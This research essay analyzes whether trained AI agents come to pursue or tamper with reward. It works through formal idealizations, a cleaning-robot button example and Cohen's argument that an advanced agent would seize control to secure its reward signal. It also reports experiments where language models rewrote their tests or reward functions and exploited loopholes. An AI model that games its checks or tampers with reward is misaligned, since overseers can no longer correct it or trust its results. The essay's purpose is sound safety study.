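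Their main theorem follows from the lemma. Under the No Heaven assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering a recognizable type of situation in which a fixed plan would make the event happen with at least some probability ε. The agent carries out the plan repeatedly, and the chance that the event hasn't happened after n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 tries and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

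The event can be the agent's own destruction, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either gets destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself, a state Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could not lose every means of destroying itself without losing many other abilities too. The theorem also applies to the agent taking control of its own reward, if that stays accessible. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or opportunities for it stop making up a positive share of the agent's time.

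The theorem shows that an agent must take every risk to guarantee success in the long run if mistakes aren't assumed to be reversible. It doesn't specify when any of this happens, and it assumes a single life without restarts. In much of reinforcement learning, the environment restarts after every attempt, so an agent that destroys itself in a simulation loses one attempt and can learn from it. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that ordinary training produces reckless agents.

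Given this, Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's readiness to stop exploring looks reasonable. They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it. This guarantee is more modest than asymptotic optimality, and Mentee's safety depends on whether the mentor avoids dangerous actions.

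### How training could produce a Bayes-optimal policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning in one fixed environment aims at a policy for that environment. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how memory-based meta-learning can instead produce a policy that deals well with uncertainty about which environment it is in. For each training episode, the developers draw a task at random without telling the agent which one. The agent starts each episode with a blank memory, and its parameters stay fixed during the episode, so it has to store whatever it learns about the task in memory. The training algorithm then updates the parameters to raise the average reward over many episodes.

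If P(θ) is the probability of drawing task θ, this average approaches

Σ P(θ) · V_θ(π)

as the number of episodes grows. This is the Bayes-optimal objective with P as the prior, so a global optimum of meta-training is a Bayes-optimal policy for the task distribution.

For example, an agent could acquire the earlier 5% prior by training on mazes of which 5% have a chest. With three attempts per maze, the best policy would again look for the chest first. The 5% is built into the average that training maximizes, so nobody has to program in a belief that chests are rare.

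This argument depends on rewarding the agent for its results. Developers could instead train it to imitate an expert who knows which mazes have a chest. The agent would then learn to go for the chest with 5% probability on its first attempt, because the expert does so in 5% of mazes. Ortega and colleagues show that such imitation leads to Thompson sampling, which is generally not Bayes-optimal.

The agent also needs enough memory to keep track of the relevant evidence, and training has to find the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call a "very strong" assumption. Unlimited data alone is therefore not enough. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives similar conditions for prediction. The model must be arbitrarily powerful and trained to optimality, with negligible generalization error.

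On small tasks, training can produce nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on ten prediction tasks and four bandits with two actions, all chosen so that they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. After training on episodes of 20 steps, the networks made predictions almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones and earned almost the optimal reward on the bandits. Separate training runs differed at first and then converged to the same behaviour. The networks' internal states also corresponded closely to the summaries of evidence that a Bayes-optimal agent would keep, such as how often each action had succeeded.

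### Evidence from transformers

Transformers can learn about a task from the text in their context without any change to their parameters, so the context serves as a kind of memory. Small transformers often come close to Bayes-optimal prediction. In the experiments reported in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap generally shrank with more training prompts and longer contexts.

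The prior comes from the training distribution, even when it is wrong for the situation at hand. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) reports experiments with transformers that predicted numbers from a description of the task, examples or both. When descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, the networks came close to the Bayes-optimal use of them. Other networks, trained with descriptions that were relevant only 90% of the time, gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 even when every test description was relevant, and got only 60% of the benefit that a Bayes-optimal predictor would have. A description alone gave no sign that reliability had changed.

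The number of different tasks in training also matters. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained transformers to predict draws from urns with balls of 12 colors. They drew M urns from a wide distribution and used only those in training. To measure a network's prior, they had it generate long sequences with no starting context and counted the colors in each. With 8 urns, the measured prior matched the training urns, as a Bayes-optimal predictor's should.

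With many urns, the networks' beliefs after a few draws were instead closer to those of a predictor that expects any urn from the wide distribution. That predictor has a better prior for new urns, but it isn't optimal for the training distribution, which contains only the M urns. With 32 urns, a network first resembled the predictor for the wide distribution, then moved towards the predictor for the 32 urns as training continued. More training can therefore bring a network closer to Bayes-optimality on its training tasks while making it worse on new ones. Similar patterns appeared in two other families of tasks.

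Choosing actions is harder than predicting, and there the recent evidence is less favorable. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, studied transformers trained on many bandits, mostly to predict the best action. In theory, such training leads to a form of posterior sampling, the family of methods that includes Thompson sampling. They tested two properties that any agent of this kind must have:

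- Its action probabilities depend only on the relevant summary of past results, such as how often it tried each action and the total reward from each.
- If it imagines how the episode will continue, its average future probability for each action equals its current one.

The networks failed every test of the first property and almost every test of the second, even where they earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling. Changing the design so that the order of past results couldn't matter did not solve the problem. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect small departures, so a failed test doesn't mean that the network is far from the ideal. But the results show that near-optimal reward is weak evidence that a network computes what the theory describes.

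These results bear only partly on Bayes-optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent also has the first property, except when several actions are equally good, but it needn't have the second. In the maze with three attempts, it is certain to go for the chest on the first attempt but expects only a 5% chance of doing so on the second.

*Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) argues that network design matters too. It proves that meta-training drives selective state-space models, which keep a running summary of the past, towards Bayes-optimal prediction. On some tasks, these models beat an idealized transformer that keeps no such summary. Real transformers can reread their whole context, so this result may not apply to them directly.

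### The task distribution as a prior

AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, while a meta-trained agent's prior covers only the tasks its developers used. This difference weakens arguments that describe a future system as "approximately AIXI" because it was trained extensively on many tasks. Even if meta-training reached its optimum exactly, the agent would be Bayes-optimal only for its training tasks. As with any global optimum, reaching it would not determine the agent's motives or what the agent does after histories that have probability zero in training.

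A mismatch between the two priors could be dangerous. Suppose the untried action has a good outcome in 1% of the training tasks, a bad outcome always wastes one step, and γ is 0.99. The best policy is to try the action, since 1% is above the threshold of 0.11%. If the agent later faces the same choice in a task where a bad outcome is permanent, and it can't tell the difference from its observations, it will try the action there too. A Bayes-optimal agent whose prior included enough tasks with permanent failures would not. Training can also make an agent too cautious. If any departure from a routine ended the reward in every training task, the best policy would never depart from it, like AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

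## What each limit predicts about reward tampering

A cleaning robot works in episodes, and its room resets after each one. In every episode it either cleans, which earns a reward of 1, or presses a button that sets its reward to 10. At the start of training, it presses the button with probability 10^(−6) per episode. The developers want a clean room, so pressing the button is reward tampering. The idealizations give different predictions about whether the robot ends up pressing it.

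### Unlimited steps when the room resets

If the probability of pressing stays at 10^(−6) per episode, the first press takes a million episodes on average. The chance of no press is 90% after 100,000 episodes and 37% after a million, by the same formula as for the grader's rare errors.

Whether the probability stays there depends on the algorithm. Suppose the robot learns by REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.1, and the algorithm subtracts the average of all past rewards before each update. Until the first press, every reward is 1, so the difference is zero and the probability of pressing doesn't change. The first press earns a reward of 10, which is 9 above the average, and the update makes pressing six times as likely. The second press comes about 165,000 episodes later on average. Eight presses are enough to make pressing more likely than cleaning. This takes about 1.2 million episodes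 in total, nearly all of them before the second press.

Without the subtraction, each cleaning episode makes cleaning a little more likely. With a learning rate of 1, the chance that the robot has not pressed after n episodes is about 1/√(1 + 2n/1,000,000), or 58% after a million. This chance tends to zero, so the robot is certain to press eventually, but it falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite. Under the sampled natural policy gradient without a baseline, with the same learning rate, every cleaning episode cuts the odds of pressing to 37% of what they were, and the chance that the robot ever presses is about 1.6 in a million.

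Unlimited training steps lead the robot to press the button only if the algorithm keeps exploring. Turner argues that a capable agent might deliberately avoid such exploration, in which case the prediction would also fail. Even where the prediction holds, the robot would never press the button in nine out of ten runs of 100,000 episodes, and watching it in those runs would not reveal that further training would lead it to do so.

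### Which errors in the reward the gradient amplifies

The exact version of REINFORCE uses the true expected reward at every step, so the button affects training even if the robot has never pressed it. The effect is very small at first. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of pressing, p, grows at the rate 18p²(1 − p)², so while p is small, 1/p falls by about 18 per step. After 50,000 steps, the robot presses the button once in 100,000 episodes. About 5,600 steps later, it presses it in half of them.

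Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this effect for softmax policies with exact gradients. They compare training on a flawed reward with training on the reward the developers intended. Suppose that the two rewards differ only on certain outputs, whose total starting probability is at most

2ε/(Δ · e^(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B is the length of the longest feature vector (B = 1 if every action has its own parameter). Then, at all times up to T, the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of outputs differ by at most ε. Shang and colleagues call such an error benign.

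The permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially as T grows, so for any fixed starting probability the guarantee eventually stops applying. The guarantee is also conservative. For the robot, it stops applying almost immediately, even though the button makes no visible difference for tens of thousands of steps. The reward for pressing the button is therefore a benign error in a short enough run, but in the limit it determines what the robot does.

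The delay can be much longer if the robot also has something worse to do than cleaning. Suppose it initially idles in 90% of episodes, for a reward of 0, cleans in nearly all the rest, and still presses in one per million. Under the exact gradient, pressing takes about 185 million steps to become common, compared with about 56,000 before. As in the example by Huang and colleagues, the probability of the highest-reward action first falls, here to below one in a billion. Shang and colleagues prove that making the best output rare enough at the start can make this kind of delay arbitrarily long. Giving the mediocre output a low reward removes the delay.

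In their examples, the developers want the highest-reward output, so getting stuck on a mediocre one is a problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints at once, and gave it half the reward for satisfying only one. When one constraint was much easier for the initial model, training could end with the model satisfying only that one. Rewarding the model only when it satisfied both could teach it both. For the robot, cleaning is the mediocre output and tampering is the highest-reward one. A reliable reward for honest work can therefore delay tampering for a very long time, even though tampering still earns the most reward.

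### Data, capacity and local optima

Now suppose the robot trains forever on a fixed set of recordings from rooms without a button. A policy that fits these recordings perfectly could either clean or press when it meets a button, so this idealization doesn't predict which it will do. If the recordings come from rooms with a button that nobody pressed, the result depends on the training method. Imitating the recordings teaches the robot to clean. Q-learning never updates its estimate of the value of pressing, so the robot presses if that initial estimate is higher than the value it learned for cleaning.

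With unlimited data and coverage, the recordings include presses. If p is the probability of pressing, the average reward is 1 + 9p. This is highest at p = 1, so the policy with the highest average reward always presses, however rare presses are in the data. If the robot collects the data with its initial policy, it needs ten million episodes to record ten presses on average.

Unlimited capacity is silent, since a large enough network can represent "always clean", "always press" and "press only when nobody is watching".

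Honest cleaning can be a local optimum. Suppose the button lies behind three doors, the robot opens each with the same probability q, and opening the first door means giving up that episode's cleaning. With q = 0.01, the robot presses the button with probability 10^(−6). Its expected reward follows the same formula as in the first maze, so following the exact gradient lowers q until the robot always cleans. With sampled rewards, no baseline and a learning rate of 1, the robot has about a one in 20,000 chance of ever pressing the button, however long it trains. Unlimited steps therefore almost always lead to cleaning here, even though this robot starts with the same probability of pressing and the same two rewards as the original robot.

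### What a Bayes-optimal robot takes reward to be

A Bayes-optimal robot may never have pressed the button and can be unsure what it does. Suppose it gives probability P to the button paying 10 and otherwise expects it to pay 0. With H episodes left, it can try the button once and go back to cleaning if nothing happens. Trying is worthwhile if

10HP + (H − 1)(1 − P) > H, which means P > 1/(9H + 1).

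With one episode left, the threshold is 10%, and with 1,000 left, it is about 0.011%. A robot with many episodes left therefore presses unless its prior probability that pressing works is almost zero.

This assumes that the robot counts the number it receives as its reward. It could instead value clean rooms and treat the number as evidence of how clean they are. Pressing the button would make the number useless as evidence, so a robot that understood this would have no reason to press it. The two robots can have the same beliefs about the button and still act differently, because they maximize different things. Both count as "Bayes-optimal" unless we specify which quantity's expected value the robot maximizes.

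The table lists the predictions. In the last column, one press sets the reward to 10 in all later episodes, whatever the robot does, and resets don't undo it.

| Idealization | Prediction | If pressing cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited steps, resets, continued exploration | Presses in nearly every episode in the end | Presses once; after that, all actions earn 10 and training stops favoring the button |
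| Unlimited steps on a fixed dataset without the button | None | None, but one press after training would be permanent |
| Unlimited data with coverage | The best policy always presses | Data from many separate robots favor pressing at once; in one endless record, cleaning also comes to average 10 |
| Unlimited capacity | None | None |
| Global optimum | Always presses | Presses in the first episode, then does anything |
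| Local optimum | Can be honest cleaning | The same, unless a chance press comes first |
| Bayes-optimal for the number received | Presses if P > 1/(9H + 1) | Presses if P > 10%, when a failed press would fix the reward at 0 |
| Bayes-optimal for clean rooms | Cleans | Cleans |
| Asymptotically optimal | Presses, however small P is | Still presses, even at the risk of a permanent 0 |

In the first row, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the baseline, a single press raises the probability of pressing only to about 6 in a million. If that press also fixes the reward at 10 forever, nothing afterwards reinforces pressing over cleaning, so the robot goes on cleaning almost every time. An observer who counted presses would think the robot was honest, although its reward no longer depended on its work and training could no longer correct it.

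### Delusion boxes

The best-known formal models of reward tampering start from agents that already plan to maximize something. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents modeled on AIXI a "delusion box", which can replace what the agent observes. As part of each action, the agent writes a small program that the box runs on signals from the outside world before they reach the agent. At first the program passes everything through unchanged.

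For an agent that maximizes reward, the reward is part of the observation, so it can program the box to output the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let P(DB) be the agent's belief that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box if it does exist. Using the box is worth more than P(DB). Not using it is worth less than P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB), even if every environment without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

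P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.1, as for the cleaning robot with rewards divided by 10, the threshold is about 53%. The robot's own threshold is much lower, at 10% or less, because the general argument assumes the agent could lose as much as possible by using the box.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box as strongly as their result requires. This is a strong assumption, as the robot with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing shows. Their result describes what a Bayes-optimal agent does once it knows about the box, and gives no reason to think that training would lead an agent to discover it.

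They also considered agents with other aims. An agent that wants its observations to match a goal uses the box to fake them, and one that wants to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. An agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn anything new from its own program. So tampering with observations can serve any aim that the agent's observations alone can satisfy, not just maximizing reward.

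In another version, the environment can read and change the agent's code. If the reward-maximizing agent can use the box, only losing its code can still lower its reward. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the optimal agent then behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* summarizes Bill Hibbard's answer, which is to define the agent's utility over its model of the environment instead of its observations. The robot that values clean rooms is an example. Such an agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, would fail in much simpler ways.

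### Designs that remove the incentive

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask which agents have an instrumental goal to tamper. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. They separate tampering with the function that computes the reward, as with the robot's button, from tampering with the information that the function receives, as with covering a dirty floor with a picture of a clean one. They don't count exploiting a badly chosen reward as tampering if the agent doesn't change how the reward is produced.

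One example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to gather diamonds, but the reward initially favors rocks. The agent can correct this by walking past a user, or it can change the reward for each object by stepping on certain tiles. An optimal agent that maximizes observed reward sets both rewards to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

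The simplest remedy is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. The agent then maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at time t, Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time, and Θ_k is the one in force when the agent chooses. Such a cleaning robot would use its current reward function to score a future with a pressed button and a dirty floor, so it would clean.

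In the grid, the two versions of this remedy give different results. If the agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions, it protects its current function by avoiding the user, and it goes on gathering rocks. If it plans as though its current function will determine all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. An agent with another design treats what the user provides as evidence about the intended reward, so it goes to the user as soon as possible, though it may also seek more information than the user would like to give.

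These results depend on causal assumptions. For both versions, the reward function must score only the state of the world and must not affect the world directly, for example by persuading others that the agent is cooperative. For the version that protects its reward function, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not fully hold. Their causal diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present.

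The analysis resembles the global-optimum idealization, but it also specifies the objective the agent pursues when it plans. A robot trained by REINFORCE on the number from the button doesn't automatically plan with its current reward function, even if its developers want it to.

### Agents that test where reward comes from

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper, with catastrophic results. An agent that learns from reward in an unknown world has to form hypotheses about what produces the reward. The robot could hypothesize that clean rooms produce it, or that the number in its reward register does. Both hypotheses fit all the data as long as the register works properly. Pressing the button once distinguishes them and confirms the one about the register.

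Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates the six assumptions behind this argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large initial bias against the hypothesis that the physical reward signal is what counts.
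4. It can test that hypothesis against the intended one, at a cost that is small according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game that it is possible to win.

The last two lead from tampering to catastrophe. Securing the signal for good would mean gaining control over anyone who might interfere with it.

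The robot example shows how the third and fourth assumptions work together. With 1,000 episodes left, testing the register hypothesis is worthwhile if the robot gives it a probability above 1/9,001. Only a strongly biased prior would put it below that. With one episode left, the threshold is 10%, so a moderate bias is enough to prevent the test. Cohen accepts that, for this reason, shortsighted agents cast serious doubt on the fourth assumption.

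Some of Cohen's critics reject the first assumption in this context, because an agent can earn reward without forming any hypothesis about where the reward comes from. Cohen agrees that this is possible in chess, where trying to win is enough. But an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, has to work out what brings reward. Cohen concludes that an agent that does well across many environments must be able to optimize reward deliberately, and would find this useful elsewhere too.

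This reply is persuasive for agents that must learn from reward as they act, but weaker for a network that developers train and then deploy with fixed parameters and no reward to observe. Cohen concedes the related point that the original argument needed the test to be possible. An agent that no longer sees its reward can't run the test, and would have to act on a weighted average of the two hypotheses. The robot would then press only if it gave the register hypothesis a probability above 10%, however many episodes remained. If it could clean and press in the same episode, it would do both.

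Other agents break other assumptions. An agent kept close to imitating humans may not act on the value of information, which would break the second assumption. An agent that has only seen chess boards may be strongly biased towards hypotheses about chess, which would break the third. An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the end of an episode may be unable to interfere with its reward, which would break the fifth. Cohen gives at most a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent from developers who ignore the problem would break at least one assumption. This figure is a personal judgment and does not follow from the argument.

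Cohen also criticizes the remedies proposed by Everitt and colleagues. An agent that plans with a given reward function doesn't need to model that function as something it could change, so Cohen considers tampering with the function not a real problem for such agents. Tampering with the function's inputs remains a problem, and Cohen argues that Everitt and colleagues' solution to it works only if the agent already has a correct model of its environment, which nobody can supply for the real world.

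The 2022 argument comes closest to the Bayes-optimal idealization, since it concerns an agent that weighs hypotheses and values information. It requires that training produce an agent that plans this way, which none of the other idealizations guarantees, but it doesn't require exact optimality or a particular prior.

### Language models that can rewrite their tests

Experiments mix reward tampering with milder ways of exploiting a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of exploitation. A model can exaggerate surface features that score well, such as length; satisfy the grader without doing the work; exploit the grader's own weaknesses; or change the environment through which the grader observes it. The last level includes rewriting tests and tampering with reward.

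In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters write access to the function that tested their code. They trained the models with GRPO on programming problems, mostly of medium and high difficulty. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus another 3 if it passed all the tests. No prompt included a suggestion to change the tests.

Both models tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of attempts from the first step, but they usually wrote new tests that their own code failed. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, they tried to solve the problems instead, with little success. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with print statements that always passed. This pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

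The experiment resembles unlimited steps with continued exploration, except that tampering was common from the start, so it gives little evidence about how long a model would take to discover a very rare opportunity to tamper. Its rewards also differ from the robot's, because an honest solution and a successful rewrite both receive 3.5. A model that could solve every problem would therefore have two equally good policies. When the problems were easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never returned to rewriting, but the other model, which solved fewer, still did. When Wu and Tang let fewer correct solutions contribute to each update, both models returned to rewriting sooner. Training can therefore move towards tampering because honest reward is scarce, and not only because tampering is rewarded more.

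Wu and Tang also looked for signs of three concepts in the models' internal activity. A measure of "shortcut" closely tracked the amount of rewriting, while measures of "deception" and of awareness of being evaluated did so less consistently. This fits a habit of taking shortcuts better than a plan to deceive the grader, but a correlation with one internal measure can't establish the motive.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, studied a loophole that didn't require tampering. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 24,379 mathematics problems whose prompts contained an exploitable shortcut. The training reward rose to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The model's score without the loophole peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the problems, and was 0 after two.

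This is close to unlimited data with coverage, because the model met the loophole throughout training and never had to search for it. More training then made the model worse at the task. When Deng and colleagues restricted the updates to a few directions learned from a short period of clean training, the score after two passes stayed between 0.51 and 0.53. The restriction didn't change the reward or its optimum, but it narrowed the set of policies that training could easily reach. Under the tightest restriction, the model hadn't reached the loophole's high reward after 400 steps. Looser restrictions kept the model from reaching it for about 200 steps, so part of the effect may be to delay the exploit rather than prevent it.

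### Tampering that training never rewarded

In an older experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, then put them in new environments where they could rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that some models did so, in less than 1% of attempts, although training had never rewarded it. Neither retraining them not to exploit the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review treats this as weak evidence for the wider risk, partly because such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

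This corresponds to a fixed training distribution without the button, so none of the idealizations would have predicted the rate of tampering. A rate below 1% can still matter if the models later go through reinforcement learning that rewards tampering. If the cleaning robot pressed the button in 0.1% of episodes, for instance, its first press would take 1,000 episodes on average instead of a million.

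### When training tampers more than the optimum does

Tampering is optimal for the robot, but training may not reach that optimum. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) found the reverse in small agents trained with PPO on grid puzzles. The agents had three artificial "needs" that grew over time. They earned extra reward for relieving these needs by exploring, picking up a key or opening a door. Some agents also had an action that reset all the needs at once.

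The extra reward equals the drop in the sum of the squared needs. Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, so an episode can bring at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 in extra reward. Solving the puzzle brings a further reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle, and on every one some solution earned more than 0.75 in total. The best solutions found used the reset once or twice and then solved the puzzle.

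PPO didn't find them. In one puzzle, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without the reset action and only 2 of 80 with it. In another, all 20 succeeded without it and none with it. The failed agents hadn't learned to do nothing but press, either, since their choices stayed close to random. Charging 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run of the first puzzle that tried it. An argument from the global optimum would have predicted that these agents solve their puzzles, and would have been wrong for runs of two million steps. (The optimum here assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only part of it.)

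Language models may get stuck in a similar way. Metoyer describes work by Çağatan and Zhao in which reinforcement learning locked language-model agents into locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones. A small bonus for more varied behaviour had no effect, and a large one made training unstable. This resembles the local-optimum case, except that these agents get stuck in the unsafe strategy.

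Almost all these experiments restore the environment after each attempt, but agents that improve their own code may not have that protection. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such agents keep changes to the software around the model from one round to the next, so tampering in one round can persist and compound in later ones. This is closer to the last column of the table, where a single press can be enough.

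## Checking the arguments that trained systems will pursue reward

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* illustrates convergence theorems with value iteration. An agent would get an extremely high reward from a drug on the other side of the world. Each sweep of value iteration carries the drug's value one step back along the route. Once that value reaches the agent's location, the optimal policy is to cross the world and take the drug. Turner argues that real learning algorithms don't force agents to do this, so the theorems don't apply to real agents, "even in spirit".

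For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step by staying at home. The drug gives a reward of 1,000 once, after 100 steps of travel without reward, and no reward follows it. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 100 and the trip is worth 1,000 × 0.99^100, or about 366, so after about 100 sweeps the agent's best choice is to leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 10 and the trip is worth only about 0.03, so the agent stays at home no matter how many sweeps there are.

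Value iteration starts with a full model of the environment, so it never has to try the drug. Exploration matters only for algorithms such as Q-learning and REINFORCE. Turner objects that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so capable agents won't explore that way, and they won't explore wireheading either.

That seems right for an agent with a single life in the real world. It is less convincing for training that restarts after every attempt, and REINFORCE with a separate parameter for every action provably keeps exploring by itself. But the theorems don't cover large networks, which share parameters between situations. So Turner is right that convergence theorems don't predict what a trained language model will do, and an argument for reward-seeking can't rely on them.

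### Planners that model-free training can produce

The drug example also shows that a planner with an accurate model of the world can pursue a reward it has never received. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't build a model of the environment. Turner predicts that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, unless its reward were something like a constant, but denies that AIXI is the limit of any real training process. That denial seems right, but the prediction is too definite because AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior.

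The writer Gwern objected that model-free training can produce a model-based learner. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network to choose between two arms of a bandit, and the better arm sometimes changes. A network with no input and no memory learns to pull the left arm and keeps pulling it after the arms swap. If the network instead has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, it can learn to switch after about five failures, without any further change to its parameters.

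Such a rule can be Bayes-optimal. If the better arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, each failure multiplies the odds that the arms have swapped by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row raise them to 1,024 to 1,000, just above even.

This refutes the claim that model-free training can't produce a system that adapts its behaviour to get reward. The argument predicts that training will produce such a system only if the arms swap during training, the network has a memory and observes its rewards, and training comes close to the optimum. Small meta-learning experiments have met these conditions. A language model that gets a single reward after finishing its answer usually doesn't observe that reward, which Ngo gives as one reason to expect reward to be a hard goal to learn. The model may, however, see close substitutes such as test results.

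Even the network that switches arms may not want reward itself. It uses past rewards to work out which arm gives more reward, and nothing in its training distinguishes wanting the reward from wanting to pull the better arm. Gwern also notes that a few lines of code that count recent rewards could replace the network. The same behaviour can therefore come from a model of the environment or from a simple habit.

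### What goes along with reward

Turner's main argument doesn't assume unlimited training. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward at the time, training doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and asking why the robot would press a button that triggers an update. Pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons instead of collecting trash. A robot that cares about trash and understands this has a reason not to press the button.

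Others reply that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but points out that training selects equally for whatever always goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Selecting for reward therefore doesn't guarantee a system that pursues reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but most people don't make fitness their aim.

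This argument is valid when the correlation in training is perfect. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end, for example, more data from the same distribution wouldn't separate the motives. But the argument doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Which of the motives that fit the training data equally well emerges depends on the starting policy and the algorithm. In 2022, Turner expected reward to be a secondary motive at most, because he thought an AI would learn to care about things like trash before it had any thoughts about reward.

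Turner has since withdrawn that argument. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner notes that language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early and training can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

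The later essay also distinguishes pursuing the reward signal itself from finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test outputs directly into a program. According to Turner, current models mostly find unintended solutions. One commenter who often says that reinforcement learning makes AI systems "want to get reward" means only that they do what an untampered reward function would score highly. This aim leads to the same actions as pursuing the signal itself unless the system gets a chance to tamper with the reward. Therefore, only the argument that training favors pursuing the signal itself depends on training that includes such chances.

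### Small gaps between reward and task

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, rejected the premise that reward and task completion are perfectly correlated. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select the reward-seeking strategy over time. If one policy has a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to find it, even if gradient descent doesn't find true optima.

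In the checklist's terms, this is a claim about where training leads from a given starting point. It requires a large but finite number of training steps and a lasting gap between the reward and the task, but training doesn't have to reach a global optimum. Reward-directed reasoning also has to occur at least occasionally and earn more reward when it does.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, described how a system might still keep a motive other than reward. If reward and task completion coincide in the agent's first examples, the agent might come to want task completion, reward or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it mostly wants task completion, and later becomes capable enough to understand its situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where the two no longer coincide. Byrnes would therefore weaken Turner's claim from "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't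 necessarily" do so. Ngo added that the avoidance need not be deliberate, because an agent that explores incompletely may learn other goals before training converges.

Turner gave a similar example. An agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If it predicts that getting the blueberry would train it to pursue blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and keep pursuing raspberries. One commenter replied that an agent able to predict this update could also predict the higher reward and would go for it. But that assumes the agent already acts on predicted reward, which is the point in dispute.

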